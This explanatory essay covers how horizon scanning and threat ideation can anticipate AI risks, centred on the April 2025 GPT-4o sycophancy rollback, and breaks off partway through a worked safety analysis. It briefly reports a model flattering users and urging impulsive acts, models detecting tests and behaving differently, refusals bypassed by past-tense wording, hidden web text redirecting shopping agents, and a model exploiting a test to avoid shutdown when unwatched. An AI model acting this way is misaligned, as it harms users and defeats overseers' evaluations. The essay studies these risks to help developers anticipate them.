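# Horizon scanning and threat ideation: anticipating AI risks before tests can show them

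## Why tests alone miss some risks

Horizon scanning and threat ideation are methods for spotting possible harms before they happen. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change. Threat ideation means thinking up ways an AI system could do damage. Engineers in nuclear safety and aircraft flight control often use this general sort of forward-looking analysis, but Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that it is not yet widely used in AI risk assessment.

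AI developers look for danger mostly by running evaluations, which are empirical tests of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Testers write tasks or questions, run the system on them and score the results. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a game called Make-me-say, which Google DeepMind uses to test for skill at manipulation. The model chats with a person who does not know about the game, and it succeeds if the person says a word that the testers chose beforehand. Before anyone can run such a test, somebody has to worry that a model might steer people in conversation, and somebody has to turn that worry into an event that a tester can count.

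Every evaluation starts from a harm or an ability that somebody has already described. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and they say the list is incomplete. Under the heading "unknown threat models", they concede that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme harm, especially for highly capable models, which could find creative strategies. They also want a developer's evaluations to cover as many plausible threats as possible. But a developer can only measure coverage against a list, and good results give little evidence about harms that are not on it.

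Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that drug regulators have an easier task than analysts of the most advanced AI systems. A regulator who fears that a new medicine will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. AI analysts cannot even list all the events whose probabilities they want to know. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have already happened. People tend to infer future risks only from the last group, a habit they call the Lucretius problem.

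### Three kinds of failure

A developer can test a model, release it, and then see it cause harm that the tests did not reveal. This can happen for three quite different reasons.

Tests may miss a risk because nobody imagined the harm or the ability behind it. GPT-3, an early large language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better on some tasks when prompted to write out its intermediate steps. Shevlane and colleagues use this as an example of an ability that the research community had not realised was there. Some earlier test scores were therefore too low, so overlooking an ability can also make existing tests unreliable. Developers do not seem to be organised to find such surprises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage severe risks, and finds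 no explicit intent to discover new categories of risk in any of them, although Amazon and G42 indicate that adversarial testing may reveal some. Published catalogues of AI risks mostly organise what people already know, according to *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), so they are of limited help in finding new ones.

Alternatively, someone may have imagined the harm, but nobody built a test for it. The people who worried about it may not have been the ones who approved the release, or the harm may have seemed minor compared with biological weapons.

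Even when a test exists, it can miss the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Wording can also mislead a tester, because a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the user puts it in the past tense. A worse problem is that some models now recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Casper and Mindermann recount that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model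 behaves as its developers intend.

These failures need different fixes. A harm that nobody has thought of must be identified before better measurement can help. When a model can recognize that it is being tested, the test itself needs to improve, since listing more harms won't help. When people knew of a harm but didn't test for it, the usual fix is to make someone responsible for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

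Real cases rarely fit under just one of these headings. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used through ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

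OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that its models go through before release:

- Question sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
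- Safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, plus the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- For models that might be at the frontier, there were checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model.
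- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and the company's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against good scores and positive feedback from users in A/B tests, and went ahead with the release, which it later described as the wrong call.

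So this was mainly a harm that people had imagined and not tested for. Casper and Mindermann tell it a little differently, as a case in which OpenAI's evaluations failed to identify excessive sycophancy, and that makes it sound more like a test with a wrong answer. There is something in this. The A/B test existed, and its result was falsely reassuring. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shaped the model in training, and the A/B test used ratings of the same kind to judge whether the update was any good. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up would improve both. (This is an inference from OpenAI's description, though it seems a fairly safe one.)

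OpenAI also partly failed to anticipate how people would use ChatGPT. It wrote that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The company knew about sycophancy but underestimated how much it would matter when people sought such advice. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

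### Acting before the evidence arrives

OpenAI found out what its update did by releasing it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then have lost much of their power to change it. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) applies the dilemma to AI testing. Weidinger and colleagues respond by testing at several points, including during training, when developers can still use the results to change the model. Google DeepMind, where they work, pairs this foresight with monitoring of real incidents.

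How serious the dilemma is depends on how the model is released. OpenAI could undo its mistake in about a day because it controlled which version of the model its users reached. A developer who lets anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can't do the same because nobody can recall the copies.

Governments face a related problem, which the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed, while measures taken early may turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put it. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that such interventions could even be harmful. Casper and Mindermann think governments should respond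 to this dilemma with early risk assessment and more transparency.

Some people doubt that imagined risks deserve the effort. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) recounts an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of future AI risks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by seventeen researchers, makes the narrower argument that the risk behind a highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. These worries are reasonable, since people can imagine harms without limit and most of them will never occur.

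Critics also say that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms AI is causing now. The evidence is mixed, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents both sides. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Some critics also say such talk distracts from today's problems by inflating hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the worry followed. Hoes and Gilardi's finding concerns individual readers, however, so critics may still be right that talk of catastrophe diverts funding and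 regulators' time.

The best reply is that choosing what to test is a much smaller step than passing a law, and I think most people on either side could accept that.

A team can draft an evaluation, run it, and drop it if nothing turns up. A sycophancy test for GPT-4o would have been a measure of this kind, so it would be allowed even if highly committal policies required strong evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds that insisting too much on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. Writing the threat down may also calm people. Carpenter and colleagues expect their scenario work to temper both overreaction and complacency, because analysts can give less weight to an implausible story once they have to spell it out.

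Even a test that takes few resources can create risks and obligations. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a dataset for testing a dangerous ability could help someone train a model to have it, and that a published result could encourage others to pursue the ability. Test results can also lead to expensive action, since several developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain ability. The argument that testing takes few resources therefore holds well for choosing and drafting tests, but less well once a result obliges somebody to act.

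### The basic terms

A horizon scan is a systematic search for early signs of change, after which experts sort and rank the findings. Public health agencies, for example, look out for new or re-emerging diseases and have to decide which early reports deserve a closer look. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) deals with this work.

Threat ideation means deliberately thinking of ways an AI system could lead to harm, with or without a malicious user. For example, a team building a travel-booking assistant might write down that a fake hotel page could trick the assistant into paying a fraudster, and that the assistant could misread a date and strand a family at an airport.

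A threat model describes a causal path from an actor or system, through the capabilities it needs, to a specific harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of cybersecurity experts using an AI model to create weapons that only states could previously build. Adding the resulting damage, such as a power cut across a city, would complete the path.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, without a claim that it will happen. Carpenter and colleagues quote one from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, whose 2024 data call asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. That date had already passed, so the scenario was clearly not a prediction.

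A forecast makes a claim about the future, with a date and a probability or range of values, so that others can score it afterwards. An example is "There is a 25 per cent chance that, before 1 July 2027, a major AI developer will withdraw a model within a week of releasing it." "AI releases are getting riskier" is not a forecast, because it gives no date, probability or range of values.

These methods form a sequence: scan, generate threats, build scenarios, forecast, test, and revise. Sycophancy is a useful example. A scan might have picked up that people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. A team generating threats would then have asked what happens when a model trained on users' approval talks to someone in distress, and a scenario would have followed one such user through several weeks of conversation. Forecasts help the team decide which threats to test first, although the weaker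 abilities that should warn of a dangerous one do not always appear in time. The test could be a set of conversations, scored before each release, in which agreeing with the user is the wrong answer. The team then uses the test results and users' reports after release to revise the list of threats, and the scan starts again.

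## Scanning for early signs of new risks

A horizon scan starts with far more material than anyone can follow up and narrows it to a short list of issues that deserve a closer look. The ecologist William Sutherland of Cambridge University and his colleagues have scanned for new threats and opportunities in wildlife conservation every year since 2009 and published the results, and researchers in biological engineering have twice borrowed their procedure. According to *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, one reason for scanning is to make it less likely that a large change will catch a profession unprepared, as the introduction of biofuels did. The conservationists have also checked what became of the issues on an earlier list, so their work is a good guide to how often the method succeeds.

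Horizon scanning looks for weak signals, meaning early and ambiguous evidence that something important may be changing, but people use the term loosely. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, says that many studies confuse horizon scanning with gathering near-term information, and that asking stakeholders for their hot topics isn't horizon scanning either. By that standard, even a large poll of the AI risks that experts worry about most would not be a scan.

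### From long list to short list

Three scans serve as models here: *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), and *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues).

| Scan | Experts | Issues submitted | Issues discussed | Issues published |
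|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | 27 | 70 | 34 | 20 |
| Kemp and colleagues | 38 (25 at the workshop) | 83 | 41 | 20 |
| Sutherland and colleagues | 26 | 96 | 35 | 15 |

(The two bioengineering figures for submitted issues leave out duplicates.)

The organisers start by choosing a subject and a time span. The conservation scan looks 5 to 10 years ahead, while Wintle and colleagues looked at most about 20 years ahead. A scan of AI risks might cover the next two years and focus on harms from AI agents that spend money on consumers' behalf.

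Each expert then consults other people and submits two to five issues. For the 2026 conservation scan, participants consulted an estimated 700 people by email, social media and conversation. The issues have to be similar in breadth, because a broad topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" covers many smaller ones and tends to outscore them, even though it is too vague to guide decisions. Wintle and colleagues addressed this by sending participants one example written at five levels of detail. Research that people could use for good or harm was too broad, a single symposium about one type of that research was too narrow, and the changing regulation of that type was about right.

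Experts find candidate risks in several kinds of sources, each with a delay or bias. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics* points out that scientific papers overrepresent whatever is easiest to fund and publish. Incident databases hold only harms that have already happened. Markets can lag too. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) counts mentions of AI in companies' annual reports. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4.8 per cent to 9.8 per cent in 2023, then to 30.4 per cent in 2024 and 41.2 per cent in 2025. The steepest rise came in the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT, when it was already obvious that AI mattered. A scanner would learn more from an unusual risk that only two or three companies mention.

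Next, the organisers remove what is out of scope or already familiar. Sutherland and colleagues dropped six issues about cuts and shifts in funding, since these were already happening and widely discussed. They also asked participants whether they had heard of each issue, and flagged three as too well known because more than 55 per cent had. Participants could argue for keeping a flagged issue, and they succeeded with one.

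The bioengineering scans were less strict about novelty. On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of a given issue on the final list that Kemp and colleagues published, so many of those issues would have failed the conservationists' test. This may not matter much if the readers are policymakers, who know less about the field than the experts do, but it would matter a good deal to an AI developer whose staff already know the literature.

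The rest of the procedure is a form of structured expert judgement, in which organisers collect experts' estimates separately, show them to the group and let the experts revise them. The Delphi technique is the oldest well-known form. Kemp and colleagues used a recent descendant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It goes as follows:

1. Every participant privately scores every issue out of 1,000 for a mixture of novelty, plausibility and likely impact. The conservationists send out the list in three different orders, so that tired scorers don't all neglect the same issues.
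2. The organisers combine the scores and keep roughly the top half or less. Participants may save an issue that is about to go out.
3. Two or three people who didn't propose an issue research it before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues called them "cynics", and asked the proposer to stay silent until at least three others had spoken.
4. The group discusses each issue, for about ten minutes in Kemp's scan, and everyone scores it again in private. Nobody has to agree.
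5. The organisers publish the highest-scoring issues. Kemp and colleagues grouped theirs by when they might matter and left them unranked, to avoid suggesting more precision than the scores could bear.

### Scoring four issues with five experts

In this invented example, five experts score four possible AI risks. Each cell gives an expert's score, followed in brackets by its rank among that expert's four scores, with 1 as the highest.

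| Issue | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Median rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots discourage users from seeking help | 620 (1) | 700 (1) | 400 (2) | 500 (2) | 800 (1) | 1 | 1–2 |
| Hidden text on web pages redirects shopping agents | 600 (2) | 650 (2) | 200 (3) | 300 (3) | 700 (2) | 2 | 2–3 |
| Agents spread errors through shared notes | 560 (4) | 550 (4) | 990 (1) | 950 (1) | 600 (3) | 3 | 1–4 |
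| Machine-written complaints swamp public offices | 580 (3) | 600 (3) | 50 (4) | 100 (4) | 500 (4) | 4 | 3–4 |

If the organisers average the scores, shared notes come first with 730 and companion chatbots second with 604. Yet three of the five experts put shared notes third or last. This happens because Experts 3 and 4 use almost the whole scale, while Expert 1 gives four scores within 60 points of each other and so has hardly any influence on the order. Converting the scores to ranks gives each expert the same influence. Taking the median, the middle of the five ranks, also prevents one enthusiastic expert from putting an issue at the top alone.

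Ranks discard how strongly an expert feels. Expert 3 scores shared notes 590 points above the next issue, but its rank shows only that it came first. The bioengineering scans therefore used Z-scores. The organisers subtract each expert's average score from each of that expert's scores, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the expert's scores vary. This corrects for generous or cautious scorers but keeps the relative size of the gaps between scores. In the example, companion chatbots lead with an average Z-score of 0.82, while hidden text (0.05) and shared notes (0.01) almost tie for second place. The method therefore matters most in the middle of the list, where the organisers set the cutoff.

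Whichever method they use, they should notice the wide range of ranks for shared notes. Experts 3 and 4 may know something the others don't, or they may have read the issue differently. Suppose these two experts describe a case at the workshop in which one agent's mistake spread to dozens of others, and Experts 1 and 2 then move the issue up to second place. Its median rank becomes 2 and hidden text falls to 3, so shared notes replaces hidden text on a short list of two. Companion chatbots need less of the group's time because everyone already agrees about them.

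Discussion does change scores in practice. Of the 20 issues on Kemp and colleagues' final list, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the eventual top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds, but some of the movement may have occurred because 13 of the 38 participants scored only in the first round and couldn't attend the workshop. The changes also didn't necessarily improve the list.

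### Scans of AI risk

*AI-enabled future crime*, by Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) at University College London, was an early attempt to rank AI threats with a group of experts. The researchers drew 20 possible crimes from academic papers, news and fiction. Over two days, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government compared the crimes by harm to victims, gain to the criminal, how easy they would be to carry out, and how hard they would be to stop. Faked audio and video of real people ranked as the greatest concern. The top group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons and tailored phishing, which uses fraudulent messages written for a particular victim. Small burglar robots that enter through a letterbox ranked low because a cage behind the letterbox would stop them.

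The top of that ranking looks good in 2026. *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks* (Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti) finds that social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access, is one of the main current uses of AI in attacks, and cites work describing faked media as nearly indistinguishable from real media. Examples of attacks by driverless car are much harder to find. But faked videos were already in the news when the London group met, so the group deserves more credit for setting priorities than for spotting something early. The group also considered only crime, so its scope would have excluded harms that involved no criminal, such as those caused by the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

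Helgeland and colleagues ran a different type of scan, which started from publications. They searched two databases for work from 2020 to 2025 on AI and cyberattacks and found 305 records. They cut these to 127 by title, 47 by abstract and 18 by reading them in full. They looked in these 18 for weak signals and for "wild cards", unlikely events with large effects. They then wrote three attack scenarios and asked experts in interviews whether these were plausible.

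Other researchers can repeat such a search, an advantage over a workshop, but it can only find what people have published. Helgeland and colleagues note that most studies of AI-driven cybercrime concentrate on technical mechanisms and neglect social, economic and political factors. Publication also takes time. Their review places fully autonomous systems among the future risks, but the newest papers it covers date from 2025, so it is a poor guide to which attacks still lie in the future in late 2026. The interviews don't solve this, because an expert who finds a scenario plausible has not said how likely it is.

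### Letting software do the reading

Much of the delay comes from manual reading. *Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* cites a finding that most medical horizon scans rely on expert opinion and lack objectivity, and argues that manual methods can't keep up with the volume of new information. For AI, some of the most useful new information comes from ordinary users.

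*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT was released. The forum was the largest public record of ChatGPT use the researchers could get. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to find recurring themes in those numbers. They did not specify the themes in advance. The network found 128 themes, and the researchers discarded 42 that were too general, too rare, or about product releases and image or video generation. They then used a language model to label each post for the remaining 86.

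To see whether a theme was growing, they calculated the share of posts about it each day and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

$$\lambda(t)=\beta_0+\sum_j \gamma_j\max(0,\,t-\tau_j)$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the theme's estimated share on day $t$, $\beta_0$ is its starting level, $\tau_j$ is the date of release $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is how much steeper or flatter the line becomes after that release. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept only the bends that appeared in at least half of the resamples.

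Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues also built PuLSE, a method for monitoring such trends as they happen, and calculate that it could have detected the rise in October 2024. The subject became widely discussed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update. So someone scanning for risks might have had about six months' warning that people were using ChatGPT in a way that OpenAI later said had not been a primary focus.

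Dai and colleagues ran the method on old posts when they already knew the outcome. An analyst in October 2024 would have seen a rising trend but would still have had to decide whether it indicated a problem, since many of the people posting may have been glad of the support. Other figures might have reassured the analyst. OpenAI later reported that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai and colleagues now publish daily results from live data, which should provide a fairer test of the method.

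What people post also differs from what they do. Posts about programming declined over the three years, and Dai and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT to program may have become too routine to mention. They warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts people's social media posts about AI harms into categories. It can pick up a harm as soon as someone affected describes it in public, without waiting for a journalist or a formal report. But it can't detect a harm unless somebody notices it and chooses to talk about it. For example, a person may never know that an AI system wrongly rejected their job application.

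### How often scans are right

The organisers of the conservation scans are happy with them. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), on the Applied Ecologist's Blog, reports a suggestion that the scans could be the most effective thing the UK's Natural Environment Research Council has ever funded, and says many participants would probably agree. Better evidence comes from *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which tracked the 15 topics from the first scan, in 2009, through the scientific literature and the news. It found that five had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

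On a generous count, 11 of 15 topics (73 per cent) went on to develop. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar figure from a health care review, in which a long-running Delphi exercise was judged accurate on 14 of 18 issues. They also acknowledge the criticism that Delphi can give people unjustified confidence in subjective opinions.

These results are respectable, but they don't show how likely a scan is to catch the next important risk. Estimating that would also require a list of the important developments that the 2009 scan left out. It would also help to track the issues that the experts voted off the list, because if those turned out to matter just as often, the scoring would have added nothing.

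Hindsight makes it harder to count hits. The 2016 conservation scan listed artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues now report that this issue has developed rapidly, citing conservationists' use of AI to identify species, process images and sound, and draw maps. These uses are a real change but are far from superintelligence, and a stricter judge might have marked the topic as not yet emerged. Some of the judges also ran the scans. Defining a hit in advance and asking outsiders to decide would remove much of the doubt.

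A correct prediction can also be of little use. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* acknowledges that the team's previous scan, done before Covid-19, named diseases that pass from animals to people, but that the team failed to consider how a pandemic of such a disease would affect conservation.

The ten-year figure probably doesn't carry over to AI. According to Kemp and colleagues, conservationists named microplastics, gene editing for invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before each caught the public's attention, so a list that took a year to produce was still early. The bioengineering teams took roughly eight and twelve months to get from workshop to publication. In Dai's data, eleven months passed between the first rise in emotional posts and the GPT-4o rollback. A team that spotted the signal at once but worked at the pace of the slower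 bioengineering scan would have published after the rollback.

The scoring procedure needn't take so long. The workshop for the 2026 conservation scan met in September 2025, and the results appeared in January. A company doesn't have to wait for a journal, so a dozen people there could score a list on Monday and discuss it on Thursday. They could repeat this every month or two, with software such as PuLSE supplying some of the candidates. Nobody has shown that this faster version would be as accurate, but the reasons for scoring privately and discussing disagreements are the same however fast the field moves.

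Faster scanning would bring more false alarms. Among 86 themes, some will seem to rise by chance, so Dai and colleagues required stronger evidence of long-run growth from each theme than they would have for a single theme. Four of the 15 topics from 2009 had come to little or nothing after ten years. That rate is tolerable if each item leads to a few days of drafting a test, but less so if each one delays a release. Readers may also stop reading the list after several false alarms.

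The results also depend heavily on who takes part. Kemp and colleagues repeated the 2017 bioengineering scan with a group that was half new and drawn from a wider spread of countries, and they got a substantially different list. They attributed the difference partly to the new participants, but they had also broadened the definition of the field, and the science had advanced. Their group still had few members from industry, government and affected communities, and the workshop lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

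Kemp and colleagues' use of devil's advocates is one remedy that is easy to copy. They secretly appointed two participants to the role and told them to propose more speculative issues. At the workshop, two other participants were assigned to challenge the prevailing view. Six of the nine issues that the first pair proposed in the first round reached the short list, and the pair were responsible for four of the final 20. On average, two of the 38 participants would have supplied about one. An AI company might do something equivalent by inviting a schoolteacher, a fraud investigator and someone who answers calls on a crisis line, and letting them score issues before the engineers speak.

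## Generating possible threats in a structured way

A horizon scan collects signs that somebody has already noticed. Threat ideation should also find harms that have left no sign yet. The obvious first step, asking a group of people what could go wrong, tends to produce a long list of malfunctions.

In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) gave 42 Google employees with experience writing prompts for language models up to ten minutes to list the harms that an email summariser could cause. Most began with technical problems, such as wrong summaries or the way the system stored data. A team that starts there could easily overlook a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the model ran smoothly while it flattered people.

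Adding people to a brainstorming session produces fewer extra ideas than one might expect. In 1958 the psychologists Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four who worked alone. Even after the researchers pooled the solitary workers' ideas and removed repeats, those sets had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), by Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, traced most of the gap to turn-taking. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others lose ideas while they wait. A team can avoid much of this loss if everyone writes down ideas alone for 15 minutes before anybody talks.

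Engineers who list threats alone may all produce lists of malfunctions. Structured methods make them start from something else. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) found more than 100 techniques used in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power, and picked ten that AI companies could apply to catastrophic risks. They advise companies to combine several of the ten.

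### A grid of actors, capabilities and settings

The simplest method is a grid. The team writes three short lists and considers every combination. Suppose a company is about to release an agent that shops and pays bills for its users, and the team writes these lists:

- **Actors:** a fraudster, a seller who wants more sales, a relative who has the user's password, and nobody with bad intentions.
- **Capabilities:** the agent reads web pages and messages, writes persuasive messages, makes payments, remembers its users' habits, and bargains with other agents.
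- **Settings:** a household, a small shop ordering stock, and a care home where staff run the agent for residents.

Four actors, five capabilities and three settings give 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations. The team then removes the impossible combinations and merges those that describe the same scenario.

| Reason | Cells removed | Cells left |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | – | 60 |
| Relatives have no password for the shop's account | 5 | 55 |
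| The care-home version of the agent cannot bargain | 4 | 51 |
| For the other three actors, the household and the shop give the same story | 15 | 36 |
| For the same three actors, misleading text matters only because the agent then pays, so reading and paying merge | 6 | 30 |

These merges are judgement calls. If the team later learns that banks refund defrauded households but not shops, it should separate those cells again.

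Someone then has to write a line about each of the 30 remaining combinations. One that looks dull at first, combining a relative, the agent's memory and a care home, becomes this threat model: "A relative who has a resident's password asks the agent when staff usually check the account, times small purchases for himself around those checks, and drains the resident's savings over several months." The team didn't need a talent for thinking like a thief to write this, and it gives a tester something to measure.

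A grid can't contain a heading that nobody wrote. If the only actors are criminals and the only capabilities are hacking and chemistry, no cell will lead to GPT-4o's flattery. A cell for it appears once someone adds "nobody with bad intentions", "keeps the user pleased" and "personal advice". (Scenario builders use a larger version of the grid, morphological analysis, to combine uncertainties about the future.)

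Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework uses three similar lists, covering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability (E-T-C). Analysts look for combinations of the three that could lead to an outcome they consider unacceptable. They call this outcome a red line and turn the concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to it into yellow lines, which serve as early warnings.

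Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this analysis to seven areas: cyber-offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The lab tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The lab could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and said that further claims would require detailed threat modelling.

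Those scores describe models that are now more than a year old. The method may stay useful for longer, but all seven areas were already familiar worries by 2025, so the method seems better suited to defining known worries precisely than to finding new ones.

### Tracing a failure back to its causes

A fault tree starts with one undesired event. Analysts ask what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on. They join causes with AND if all of them must happen, and with OR if any one is enough. If the lowest-level causes are independent and analysts can estimate the probability of each, they can calculate the probability of the undesired event.

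Take the shopping agent again, with invented numbers. For each bill, there is a 2 per cent chance that a fraudster's fake invoice reaches the agent through a web page and a 3 per cent chance that one arrives by email. The agent misses 10 per cent of fakes, and an automatic payment check misses 5 per cent of those that get past the agent. The probability that the agent pays a fraudster is then:

$$[1-(1-0.02)(1-0.03)]\times 0.10\times 0.05\approx 0.00025$$

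That is about one bill in 4,000. Now suppose the payment check runs on the same language model as the agent, so that any wording that fools one also fools the other. The last factor becomes 1, and the probability rises to about one in 200. The tree looks the same in both cases, so an analyst who didn't ask how the check works would be wrong by a factor of twenty. A real fraudster would also keep changing the wording until something worked, which would raise the 10 per cent figure.

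Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, raise the more basic objection that engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways that the diagram doesn't include. Koessler and Schuett also consider fault trees too simple on their own, because the trees reduce interacting technical, economic and political causes to events that either happen or don't.

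Koessler and Schuett do recommend a looser, related method, the fishbone diagram. The team writes the undesired event at the head of a fish, draws a bone for each category of cause, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In their aviation example, the event is a tyre failure. Under equipment, the team lists mismatched tyres, which it traces to someone replacing an old tyre with a newer version. For AI, they suggest asking how a model might take advantage of a test to avoid a shutdown, and whether there are moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift between researchers. Free brainstorming often misses that kind of detail. They admit that people who have thought about a problem for years may get nothing new from asking "why?" again.

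Probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, combines such diagrams with estimates of likelihood and severity. In its classical form it assumes that analysts can largely specify the failures in advance, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out, and this assumption is doubtful for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore changed the procedure. Assessors start from a catalogue of an AI system's features in four groups:

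- its capabilities
- its knowledge of particular fields
- its affordances, meaning what its surroundings let it do
- the parts of society it could affect

They trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from each area of society to the features that could damage it. They then place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which might each span a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

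Working in both directions is an improvement because a path that looks unimportant from one end may be obvious from the other. The bands are still people's opinions, though, and a report card can make them look more certain than they are. The written assumptions may therefore be more useful than the bands.

### When every part works

OpenAI's sycophantic update doesn't fit easily into a fault tree because it is hard to identify a part that failed. Its training used the feedback signals OpenAI chose, the A/B test ran, and users gave their ratings.

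System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for such cases. Safety engineers use it in aviation, among other fields, and it treats safety as a matter of control: somebody has to keep a process within limits, using commands and feedback. GPT-4o can serve as an example for its four steps. (The analysis is an illustration and not one that OpenAI published.)

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is that a vulnerable user comes to harm. The hazard, a state that could lead to the loss, is that a sycophantic model stays in use.
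2. **Draw the control structure.** OpenAI's staff decide which version runs. Testers' comments, ratings and complaints tell them how it behaves.
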